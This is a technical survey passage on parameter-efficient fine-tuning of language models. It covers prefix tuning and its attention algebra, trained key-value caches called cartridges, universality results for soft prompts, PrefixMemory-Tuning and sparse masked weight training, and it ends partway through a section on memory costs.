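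Good starting values can make the network unnecessary. Li and Liang found that, when data were scarce, starting from the activations of real words worked much better than starting from random numbers, even with irrelevant words such as "elephant" and "divide". *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) later trained prefixes directly, starting from the keys and values of real text. On questions about medical records, prefixes that started from random vectors reached 29.9% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for those that started from the keys and values of random tokens and 55.3% for those that started from the keys and values of the records' opening tokens. Keys and values taken from real text are related at first, because the frozen weights compute both from the same vector, but nothing maintains this relation during training.

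### Results on GPT-2 and BART

Li and Liang's main tests had the model turn tables of facts into prose. Given "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop", for example, it might write "Starbucks serves coffee." The datasets were E2E, about restaurants; WebNLG, which covers 14 subject areas; and DART, which has tables on any subject. The scores below are BLEU scores for GPT-2 medium. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with reference texts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

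| Method | Share of parameters | E2E | WebNLG | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 68.2 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| Bottleneck adapter | 3% | 68.9 | 54.9 | 45.2 |
| Bottleneck adapter | 0.1% | 66.3 | 50.2 | 42.4 |
| Prefix | 0.1% | 69.7 | 55.1 | 46.4 |

The prefix beat the adapter of the same size by 4.1 points on average and did slightly better than an adapter thirty times as large. Its big lead over full fine-tuning on WebNLG comes from subjects missing from the training data. With 50 to 500 training examples, prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, though the gap narrowed as the number of examples increased.

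Summarization was harder for prefix tuning than generating text from tables. On XSUM, full fine-tuning of BART, an encoder-decoder model, gave a ROUGE-L of 37.25. A prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model reached 36.05, and one with 0.1% reached 35.05. Li and Liang point out that XSUM has four times as many examples as the table datasets on average and inputs 17 times as long, and that summarizing may be more complex.

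Later work also found that prefix tuning scored lower than full fine-tuning on summarization. *Discourse-Aware Soft Prompting for Text Generation* (Ghazvininejad, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2021) reports 35.47 on XSUM with a prefix and 37.42 with full fine-tuning. The gaps were larger on two other summarization datasets, PubMed (24.57 against 27.74) and Wikihow (28.27 against 34.89). GPT-2 and BART are long out of date, and these scores are weak evidence of how a prefix would compare with full fine-tuning on a current model.

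### Depth, length and position

To test the effect of depth, Li and Liang trained only the input embeddings at the prefix positions and let GPT-2 compute the layers above, as in prompt tuning. On E2E, the score fell from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten vectors and to 48.1 with one. Twenty vectors scored 61.9, so a longer prefix did not make up for training only the input layer. This is consistent with the results of Lester and colleagues, whose soft prompts matched full fine-tuning only on models far larger than GPT-2.

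Prefixes seem to matter most in the upper layers. When Ghazvininejad and colleagues restricted the prefix to BART's upper layers, validation ROUGE-L on XSUM was 33.4, close to the 34.2 with all twelve layers. Using only the lower layers gave 26.9. If these results carry over to other architectures, a soft prompt has its trainable parameters at the input, the least effective end of the model.

Lengthening the prefix improved test scores up to about 10 positions on table-to-text and 200 on summarization. Prefixes longer than that had lower training loss but slightly worse test scores, a sign of overfitting.

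Li and Liang also tried placing the trained vectors between the input and the output. This scored 67.9 on E2E with one position and 66.7 with twenty. They attribute the loss, compared with placing the vectors first, to the fact that vectors placed after the input can influence only the output and not how the model processes the input.

In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) applied prefix tuning to language understanding and described their method as "not conceptually novel". They trained vectors in every layer of models with 335 million to 10 billion parameters, and usually replaced the prediction of a label word with a small trained classifier. Training between 0.1% and 3% of the parameters was enough to come close to full fine-tuning on most tasks. On BoolQ, the 355-million-parameter RoBERTa scored 86.9% with full fine-tuning, 84.8% with P-tuning v2 and 62.3% with a soft prompt,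 which is almost exactly the score for always answering "yes". At 10 billion parameters, all three methods were within 0.1 points of each other.

The difference was largest on SQuAD 1.1, where the model marks the passage that answers a question. RoBERTa's score for overlap with the correct passage was 94.4 with P-tuning v2 and 12.0 with a soft prompt. The small classifier probably doesn't explain the difference in general, since replacing it with label words changed BoolQ accuracy by only 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues found the expansion network less essential than Li and Liang had. It helped on some datasets but made little difference or hurt performance on others, including BoolQ.

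### Trained caches as stored documents

When a language model generates text, it saves the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In Llama 3 8B, this cache takes up 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so a 128,000-token document needs about 17 GB, roughly as much as the model's weights. A prefix has the same format as this cache, and since 2025 researchers have used prefix tuning to replace a document's cache with a much smaller trained one, which Eyuboglu and colleagues call a cartridge.

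Simply training the cache to predict the document's text was not enough. The cache memorized a financial filing almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model could not use it to answer most other kinds of question. The recipe that worked, which Eyuboglu and colleagues call self-study, has three steps:

1. Take a chunk of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and have the model write a question or request about it. Generic instructions of five types, such as asking for a summary or a creative task, add variety.
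2. Have the same model respond with the chunk in view.
3. Train the cache so that the model, without the chunk, assigns the same probabilities to each next token in these conversations as it did with the chunk.

For conversations $x$ about chunks $\tilde c$, the trained cache $Z$ minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,\tilde c)}\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid \tilde c,x_{<i})\;\|\;P_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big),$$

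where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The cache starts as the keys and values of the document's first tokens, and Eyuboglu and colleagues keep the very first one fixed because this makes training more stable.

Averaged over their benchmarks, the trained caches matched the quality of giving the model the full text while using 38.6 times less memory, which let a server generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Memory use fell by up to 10 times on LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patient records, and by up to 100 times on QASPER, which covers research papers. A cache can also hold a document that exceeds the model's context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one for Llama 8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens at once, from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers. Training takes about half an hour on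 eight H100 processors for a model of this size, so it is worthwhile only for documents that people query often.

The "matched" in these results depends on what the cache is compared with. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained one cache per document for Qwen3-8B and compared it with giving the model only the right document:

| Dataset | No document | Full text | Cache, 2× smaller | Cache, 20× smaller | Cache, 100× smaller |
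|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (patient records) | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| QuALITY (narratives) | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |
| TechQA (technical support) | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, ran the published recipe on LongHealth with Llama 3.1 8B and found no cache size that met both an accuracy target and a tenfold saving. Even a cache half the size of the original lost six points. Training raised accuracy from 48.7% at the starting values to 59.2%. The same model scored only 65.5 with the full records of ten patients in view at once, so a cache can look as good as the text if the text includes a lot of irrelevant material. Dense tables of figures compress worst, and short technical notes lose nothing at 100-fold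 compression.

*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) describes an alternative that takes less compute and skips most of the training. The method, *Attention Matching*, compresses an existing key-value cache so that attention gives nearly the same results. In one test, Qwen3-4B scored 0.104 with no document, 0.444 with the full cache and 0.416 with a cache 5% of the original size.

Eyuboglu and colleagues found that two caches trained separately could be loaded together to answer questions about both documents. This works poorly with many caches. Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 patients' caches at once and got 26.0% accuracy on five-way multiple-choice questions, below the 37.5% that the model scores with no record at all. When they included other patients' caches as distractors during training, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Shepard traced part of the problem to the token that marks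 the start of a text, which appears once in a normal input but once per cache when caches are combined. Loading eight caches lowered the score by 26.25 points, and deleting the seven surplus start tokens recovered 13.75 of them.

A single cache can also interfere with questions unrelated to its document. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with general-knowledge questions and with instructions that a program can check were followed. Trained caches lowered performance on both more than the uncompressed document did, and the model sometimes attributed its answers to the irrelevant document or invented quotations from it. With ordinary attention, a model can largely ignore irrelevant text, but self-study trains the cache only on questions about its own document, so the loss doesn't penalize the cache for influencing other answers.

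Laguna and colleagues tried two remedies. The first drew 5% of the training material from general conversations, on which the cache was trained to match the model's output without a cache. This removed much of the interference with little or no loss of accuracy on the document. The second leaves the cache unchanged and adds a router, which compares each query with the self-study questions and loads the cache only if they are similar enough. The router accepted over 90% of relevant queries and rejected over 90% of irrelevant ones. The base model answers rejected queries with no cache loaded, so the cache cannot interfere with those answers.

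## What a prefix can and cannot change in attention

A prefix affects how a model processes text only through attention, and algebra gives the exact limit on what it can change there. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, concluded from this limit that prefix tuning can bring out skills a model already has but may fail to teach it new ones. Later work has narrowed that conclusion without disputing the algebra.

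### One attention head with a prefix

Take one head and one content position $i$. Its score for content position $j$ is $s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. Without a prefix, the attention from $i$ to $j$ and the head's output at $i$ are

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i},\qquad Z_i=\sum_r e^{s_{ir}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j.$$

Now add one prefix position with a trained key $k_0$ and a trained value $v_0$. Position $i$ gives it the score $s_{i0}$. The queries and the content keys are the same as before, so the numerators $e^{s_{ij}}$ don't change. The denominator gains one term:

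$$A'_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i0}}+Z_i},\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{e^{s_{i0}}}{e^{s_{i0}}+Z_i}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes. The rest of the denominator makes up the share $1-\lambda_i$, so

$$A'_{ij}=(1-\lambda_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

Every content position loses the same fraction of its attention, and the ratio between any two of them stays at $e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$. Putting the new weights into the output gives

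$$o'_i=(1-\lambda_i)\,o_i+\lambda_i v_0.$$

The prefix moves the output along a straight line from its old value towards $v_0$. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) gave this formula to compare prefixes with adapters, and Petrov and colleagues later worked out what it implies for learning.

Suppose three content tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the prefix position has a score of 3.

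| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Exponential of the score | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1 | 20.086 |
| Attention without the prefix | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | – |
| Attention with the prefix | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.644 |

The first token gets 2.7 times as much attention as the second in both cases. If the tokens' values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the prefix's value is (0, 2), the output moves from (0.665, 0.245) to (0.237, 1.375). At another position with the same content scores but a prefix score of 0, the prefix would get 0.083 of the attention and the output would be (0.610, 0.390). The query determines how far the output moves, but it always moves towards the prefix's value, (0, 2).

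No key and value for the prefix can make the third token receive more attention than the first, but a simple change to the weights can. For example, reversing the sign of the query matrix changes the scores to −2, −1 and 0, and the attention to 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

With several prefix positions, $v_0$ becomes a weighted average of their values, and the weights depend on the query. A long prefix can therefore pull different positions towards different points. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes make little use of this freedom, because attention was split among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input. They suspect a conflict between attracting attention and setting the direction of the change, since in their version of the method the frozen matrices compute both the key and the value from one trained vector. This is only a hypothesis, and in experiments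 by Le and colleagues a shared vector beat independent keys and values, which suggests that sharing does more good than harm.

A layer also has many heads, each with its own $\lambda_i$. A prefix can take almost all the attention in one head and almost none in another, which changes how much each head's attention to the text contributes to the layer's output.

### The layers above

The derivation takes the queries, keys and values as given. In the lowest layer that has a prefix, they are those of the base model, and Petrov and colleagues confirmed in the first layer of LLaMA that the ratios hold. Higher layers receive altered vectors. To see what follows, ignore the feed-forward sub-layer, the residual connection and the normalization, so that the outputs $o'_i$ go straight into the next layer. If $H$ combines that layer's query and key matrices, including the scaling, its score for positions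 $i$ and $j$ is

$$\lambda_i\lambda_j\,v_0^{\top}Hv_0+(1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\,o_i^{\top}Hv_0+\lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,v_0^{\top}Ho_j+(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,o_i^{\top}Ho_j.$$

The last term is the old score, scaled down. The term with $v_0^{\top}Ho_j$ depends on the content at $j$, so it can favour some tokens over others. Let the old scores again be 2, 1 and 0, let $\lambda$ be one half everywhere, and let $v_0^{\top}Ho_j$ be 0, 0 and 4 for the three tokens. The first two terms are then equal for all three tokens and cancel in the softmax. The remaining terms add up to 0.5, 0.25 and 1, which give attention weights of 0.292, 0.227 and 0.481, so the third token goes from having the least attention to having the most.

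One restriction remains in this simplified model: the contents of two positions interact only through the old matrix $H$, whereas full fine-tuning can change $H$ itself. Nobody has proved a comparable restriction for a real model, which has nonlinear feed-forward layers between attention layers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), who classify 382 methods mathematically in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, limit the result to ratios that are fixed relative to the same layer without its prefix, and relative to the base model only at the lowest layer with a prefix. They add that "no network-level impossibility follows".

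Li and colleagues also qualify the usual assumption, shared by Li and Liang and later by Petrov and colleagues, that some prefixes can do things no soft prompt can. They prove this only for an example with one layer and one token, and leave the general case open. A prefix has more free parameters than a soft prompt, but that doesn't settle the question, because two different sets of keys and values can produce the same outputs.

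Copying a soft prompt into a prefix also requires numbering the positions consistently. In a small test model with rotary position encoding, the outputs of the two versions agreed to about $10^{-15}$ when the content positions started after the prefix in both, and differed by 1.3 otherwise.

### Experiments with small transformers

Petrov and colleagues tested this limit on a small transformer with one layer and one head, trained from scratch to sort ten digits between 0 and 7 into ascending order. It did this with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning on descending order reached 85%, while training a one-position prefix for the same task reached 0%. The attention patterns fit the theory. The base model attended first to the smallest digits, and full fine-tuning reversed this, but the prefix did not.

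They then trained models on four tasks at once: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so the models' accuracy on each task was about 25%.

| Training before the prefix | Layers, heads | Task for the prefix | Prefix length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | 1, 1 | Descending sort | 1 | 0% |
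| Four tasks | 1, 4 | Each of the four | 1 | 90–98% |
| Four tasks | 40, 4 | Ascending sort, then add 1 | 12 | 93% |
| Four tasks | 40, 4 | Count equal digits | 12 | 1% |

A single prefix position was enough to select a task. Petrov and colleagues think the attention heads work on all four tasks in parallel and put the results in different directions of the residual stream, and that the prefix's contribution to the stream biases the feed-forward layer towards one of them. In support of this, the activations for different tasks formed separate clusters only when a prefix was present.

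The third task was new but combined two familiar ones. The last task replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. It requires finding equal digits and counting them, which the model had never had to do. The number of parameters does not explain the prefix's failure on this task. In a four-layer model with the same training, LoRA reached 92% accuracy on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters stayed at 0%.

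This comparison is good evidence that LoRA can learn things a prefix does not, but it doesn't show that fixed attention is the reason. Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, so the query and key matrices stayed frozen in that run too. LoRA succeeded by changing each position's vector between attention layers. The prefix may have failed because it lacks a way to do that, or because gradient descent did not find a prefix that works. Only the one-layer sorting test isolates the attention ratios, because its model has no second attention layer where they could change.

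Petrov and colleagues suggest that failed prefix tuning could be a sign that a model lacks some skill. That inference is risky, since Li and Liang found that training a prefix can fail because of the learning rate or the starting values. Petrov and colleagues also say that their tests are mostly toy problems, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

### Theorems in the other direction

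Another result in the same paper seems to point the opposite way. Suppose the vocabulary has 10 tokens and the model has to answer one input token with one output token. There are $10^{10}$ possible tables of answers, and an ordinary token placed in front can select at most 10 of them. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one trained vector can select any of the $10^{10}$. The vector has one entry per input token, which encodes the answer to that input, and the model reads the entry for the input it receives.

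In a real model, a trained vector can also produce more outputs than a token can. Prompting LLaMA with each of its 32,000 tokens alone produced 24,426 different completions. Controlling the first vector directly produced at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, extended the idea to continuous functions on whole sequences. They consider functions for which any change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Rounding inputs and outputs to a fine grid leaves finitely many functions. They number these functions and construct a transformer that uses the soft prompt as the number of the one to compute. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved that much smaller models suffice. One attention head with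 a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function of a single vector, and a number of layers proportional to the sequence length is enough for functions of sequences.

All these proofs choose the model's weights to suit the purpose. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed that condition for functions of one vector. They take a single attention layer with random, untrained weights and show that, with probability one, suitable soft prompts exist for every sufficiently smooth function. The construction makes attention carry out a standard statistical method, kernel regression. Given known values $y_1,\dots,y_n$ of a function at points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, kernel regression estimates it at $x$ by

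$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_{i} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}.$$

This estimate, like attention, is an average with exponential weights. Each prompt vector stands for one known point. Hsu and Lai solve a system of linear equations for each vector so that its attention score matches the exponent and its value matches $y_i$. For example, suppose the function is 5 at $x = 0$, 1 at $x = 1$ and 7 at $x = 2$. With a bandwidth $h$ of 0.5, the estimate at $x = 1$ is 2.07, because the neighbouring points still affect the average. With a bandwidth of 0.25, it is 1.003. Improving accuracy between the known points requires more known points.

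The number of vectors needed can be very large. For functions with a bounded rate of change, the error shrinks roughly like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of prompt vectors and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Halving the error takes 4 times as many vectors if $d$ is 2, and 1,024 times as many if $d$ is 18. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with one attention layer and one head can be universal even for functions of whole sequences. They also prove that memorizing an arbitrary dataset can take a number of soft-prompt vectors that grows exponentially with the required precision.

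### Why the results are compatible

The formula for one head holds in all these constructions, including Hsu and Lai's. The input vector also attends to itself, which would spoil the estimate, so they raise the scores of all the prompt vectors until this contribution is negligible, pushing $\lambda_i$ close to 1. The ratios among content positions are still fixed, but they no longer matter because the output comes almost entirely from the prompt's values. The output still varies with the input because the query determines how attention is divided among the prompt vectors, a freedom that Petrov and colleagues' trained prefixes hardly used. The thesis *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) gives the same explanation in general terms, attributing universality to attention's ability to approximate smooth functions, without any change in attention over the content.

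When $\lambda_i$ is close to 1, however, the head's output depends almost only on the query at its own position, which is enough for a function of one vector. Sorting needs information from all ten digits, and in a one-layer model this information enters only through the old output $o_i$ and the total $Z_i$, both of which are computed as they were before the prefix was added. For functions of whole sequences, Petrov and colleagues' construction uses more layers to carry information between positions, while Hu, Wang and colleagues' needs only one attention layer. Both constructions rely on particular weights, whereas the sorting model's weights came from training on a different task.

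Wang, Chauhan and colleagues describe two examples that a given one-layer transformer cannot fit with any soft prompt, whatever its length. Both inputs end in the same token, so the final position has the same query in both, and the prompt pulls both outputs towards the same point $p$. The first output can move from $o_1$ to its target $t_1$ only if $p$ lies on the ray from $o_1$ through $t_1$, and $p$ must also lie on the corresponding ray for the second example. In three or more dimensions, two rays usually don't meet, and a longer prompt doesn't help because $p$ must still lie on both.

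In experiments by Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, lengthening the prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while training the feed-forward layer, fully or with LoRA, brought it almost to zero. The theorem requires some conditions on the weights. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) states the theorem only for a single head, although Wang, Chauhan and colleagues say it extends directly to several.

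The universality theorems fall short of practice in two more ways. They prove that a suitable prompt exists, but not that gradient descent will find it, as *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes of Petrov and colleagues' proof. And if the prompt works as a table of answers, someone must already know the answers. Such a table can still be useful when the task is to supply information. The trained caches of Eyuboglu and colleagues hold the contents of documents new to the model, and the frozen model can use them because it can already look things up in a text. Petrov and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that a prefix can teach a new operation, rather than that it can supply new facts.

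### Prompts as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* reaches limits of a similar kind without looking at attention at all. A model trained to predict sequences from many different tasks $\tau$ should ideally behave like a Bayesian, averaging the predictions for each task according to how probable the task is given the text so far:

$$P(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\int P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,d\tau.$$

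A prompt then works as evidence about $\tau$. If the target is a single task from the training mixture, a long enough prompt can bring that task's posterior probability close to 1. Prompting may fail if the target is itself a mixture of tasks, because evidence tends to concentrate the posterior on one of them. It may also fail if the target task had zero probability in training and calls for substantially different behaviour.

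The Google DeepMind researchers tested this with coin flips. They trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network without attention, on sequences from coins whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They first tried to prompt both networks to predict flips of a coin with a 20% chance of heads. An ideal predictor that has seen $h$ heads in six flips puts the chance of heads on the next flip at $(h+1)/8$, so six ordinary tokens can bring its prediction to 12.5% or 25% but not to 20%. A soft prompt of six vectors reached the best possible performance on both networks, and no sequence of six ordinary tokens did.

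For the second target, each sequence came from a coin with either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, so the best predictor considers only these two possibilities. Soft prompts improved on the base model but did not reach the optimum, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached it on both networks, as did LoRA on the transformer. The Bayesian argument strictly covers only prompts made of ordinary tokens, because soft prompts can put the network into states that no text produces. The failure on such a simple target is therefore informative, but it is an experimental result from small networks and does not prove a general limit on soft prompts.

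The researchers also trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights. Six vectors brought its predictions close to the best possible for sequences of up to 50 flips, the length used in tuning, but performance fell quickly beyond that. Soft prompts had little effect on an untrained LSTM. A random network has no learned skills, so the transformer result does not fit the view that prompts only select among such skills. It fits better with Hsu and Lai's theorem, in which the effect comes from the structure of attention.

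### Moving the prefix out of the softmax

On current models, prefix tuning has mostly lost out to LoRA. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, attribute this to the shared denominator, which makes the prefix and the text compete for attention. They argue that fixed attention ratios are not the cause, because prefixes in deep models changed the attention patterns considerably and still performed badly.

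A prefix's share of attention depends on the length of the text. If all scores are equal, a prefix of 32 positions gets half the attention when the text has 32 tokens, but only 1% when it has 3,200. Training can raise the prefix's scores, but each would have to exceed the text's scores by 4.6 for the prefix to get half the attention with the long text. With the same scores, the prefix would get 99% of the attention with the short text. No fixed margin suits both lengths, though the scores do vary with the query.

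Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a similar result for prompts made of ordinary tokens. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely help, and very long prompts will probably make the model give the same answer to all inputs with the same length and last token.

A related drawback is that adding a prefix generally changes the output from the start, because the prefix's share $\lambda_i$ of the attention is never exactly zero. LoRA, by contrast, begins at exactly the base model. Li and colleagues show that a prefix also cannot be merged into an ordinary attention head. When the text has only one token, such a head gives it all the attention, and the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. With a prefix, the token's share varies with the input, and in general no choice of weights reproduces this. An earlier method, LLaMA-Adapter,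 keeps the trained positions from competing with the text for attention by giving them their own softmax and adding the result through a gate that starts at zero.

PrefixMemory-Tuning goes further, in three steps:

1. Compute attention over the text and attention over the prefix separately, and mix them in fixed proportions.
2. Replace the exponential similarity between a query and a prefix key with a product of simple functions, $\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(k)$. The prefix's keys and values then enter only through sums that do not depend on the query.
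3. Replace the sum over keys and values with a freely trained matrix $M$, and drop the remaining denominator.

The output becomes

$$o'_i=o_i+\phi(q_i)^{\top}M.$$

For given inputs, attention over the text now stays exactly the same, and the size of the added term doesn't depend on the length of the text. Setting $M$ to zero gives the base model. The added term also varied in more directions than a prefix's contribution did.

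Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two models with one training example per class. LoRA+ is a version of LoRA that uses different learning rates for the two thin matrices. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and dataset | PrefixMemory | Prefix | LoRA | LoRA+ | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GoEmotions | 45.2 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 39.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, DBpedia | 92.7 | 61.3 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
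| Llama 2 7B, BigBench | 71.2 | 21.3 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GoEmotions | 37.3 | 21.2 | 26.8 | 32.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, DBpedia | 96.9 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, BigBench | 76.6 | 52.0 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |

The average gain over an ordinary prefix is 29.4 points, far too large to be due to chance. The gain over LoRA is 8.1 points, but changing LoRA's learning rates, as LoRA+ does, removes more than half of that lead and leaves 3.3 points.

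On mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on up to 50,000 critiques of worked solutions. With the full set, PrefixMemory-Tuning beat LoRA by 60.0% to 47.5% on AMC23 and by 23.3% to 16.7% on AIME24, a difference of two problems out of 30. On Minerva-Math it scored 62.5% against LoRA's 23.9%. This larger gap is the hardest result to interpret, because the method had scored only 25.7% with 10,000 critiques, while its AMC23 score was the same with 10,000 as with 50,000. The method slowed generation slightly, with the 7B model producing 37.1 tokens per second, compared with 38.9 with a prefix and 39.9 with neither.

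The new method removes the competition in the softmax and also replaces the prefix with a more flexible function. The comparisons in the table do not separate these two changes, so the gains do not establish that the competition limited prefix tuning. The replacement is also much closer to an adapter than to a prefix. It applies a frozen matrix to each position's vector to get the query, then a nonlinear function, then a trained matrix, which makes it a small feed-forward network running beside attention.

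## Training a selected subset of weights

Masked training changes a small share of the base model's weights and freezes the rest. It can therefore alter parts of the model that soft prompts and prefixes cannot, such as the query and key matrices.

### One masked update

Before training begins, a selection rule fills in the mask $M$ with ones and zeros. Each step then multiplies the gradient by it, entry by entry:

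$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\,(M\odot\nabla_W\mathcal{L}).$$

Masking the gradient does not fully freeze a weight under AdamW, a common optimizer, because AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. To keep the unselected weights fixed, the mask has to cover the whole update.

After training, the weight difference is zero outside the mask, so an operator needs to store only the changed entries and their positions. In *Super-Tuning*, Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026) trained 21 million parameters of Llama 3 8B with LoRA and the same number with a mask. The sparse file took up 160 MiB, compared with 80 MiB for the LoRA file, because it also stored an index for every value. Once the operator adds the stored values to the base weights, the model runs at its original speed.

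### Choosing the weights

The simplest way to choose which weights to train is by type. Many older transformers compute $Wx+b$ in each linear layer, and *BitFit* (2021) trains only the bias vectors $b$ and a small classifier on top. Biases make up less than 0.1% of BERT, yet the results were comparable to full fine-tuning. BitFit did less well in *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where RoBERTa-base averaged 86.7 across six language-understanding scores with BitFit, 88.7 with full fine-tuning and 90.0 with LoRA. The method also can't be used on LLaMA, whose layers have no biases.

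Diff pruning learns the selection during training. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning* (2020) adds a difference vector $\delta$ to the frozen weights $\theta$ and penalizes the number of its non-zero entries:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\|\delta\|_0.$$

Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of changed weights, so the method trains a value and a smooth approximation of an on-off gate for each weight. Because this doubles the number of trained parameters, Lialin and colleagues list the method as training 200% of the parameters. The finished update is small, but training takes more memory than full fine-tuning.

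The FISH mask, which Sung, Nair and Raffel introduced in 2021, fixes the selection in advance. It keeps the weights with the largest estimated Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. With $N$ labelled examples, a common estimate is

$$\hat F_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log P_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}.$$

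The Fisher score squares each example's gradient before averaging, so gradients with opposite signs don't cancel. If a weight's gradient is 1 on half the examples and -1 on the other half, its average gradient is 0 but its Fisher score is 1.

Ansell and colleagues took their rule from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match it when trained alone. Their method has three steps:

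1. Fine-tune all the weights, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$.
2. Select the $K$ weights with the largest $|\theta_{1,i}-\theta_{0,i}|$.
3. Reset every weight to $\theta_0$ and train again, updating only the selected ones.

This method chooses weights by how far each one moved during full fine-tuning, so it requires a complete full fine-tuning run first. It saves storage but not training memory.

SIFT (sparse increment fine-tuning) uses a single batch of examples to select which weights to train. It computes the gradient on that batch, selects the entries with the largest absolute values, and keeps the selection fixed. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*, justify this on the grounds that gradients in a pretrained model are unevenly distributed. In one layer of RoBERTa-large, 1% of the entries accounted for 99% of the gradient's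 norm. With 0.8 million trained parameters each, SIFT and LoRA both averaged 88.6 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning.

Picking the largest gradients across a whole network can put most of the selected weights in the top layers. GPS, a method for vision models described in *Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by selecting weights separately for each neuron. Here "neuron" means one output of any weight matrix, a wider sense than the feed-forward units described earlier. For each output $i$, GPS trains the $K$ incoming weights with the largest $|\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W_{ij}|$, usually with $K = 1$. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is one weight in 4,096, or 0.024%.

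### Why sparse training can use as much memory as full fine-tuning

Multiplying a gradient by a mask requires having the gradient first. For a linear layer, the gradient of one weight is a sum over token positions $t$,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}=\sum_t \delta_{ti}\,x_{tj},$$

where $x_{tj}$ is the layer's input and $\delta_{ti}$ is the gradient with respect to its output. Graphics processors are fast at computing this sum for the whole matrix and much less suited to computing it for scattered entries. A simple implementation therefore produces every gradient, zeroes most of them and passes the full-sized result to the optimizer, which keeps two running averages for each entry. At 32-bit precision, those averages take 134 MB for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, however few of its weights are being trained.

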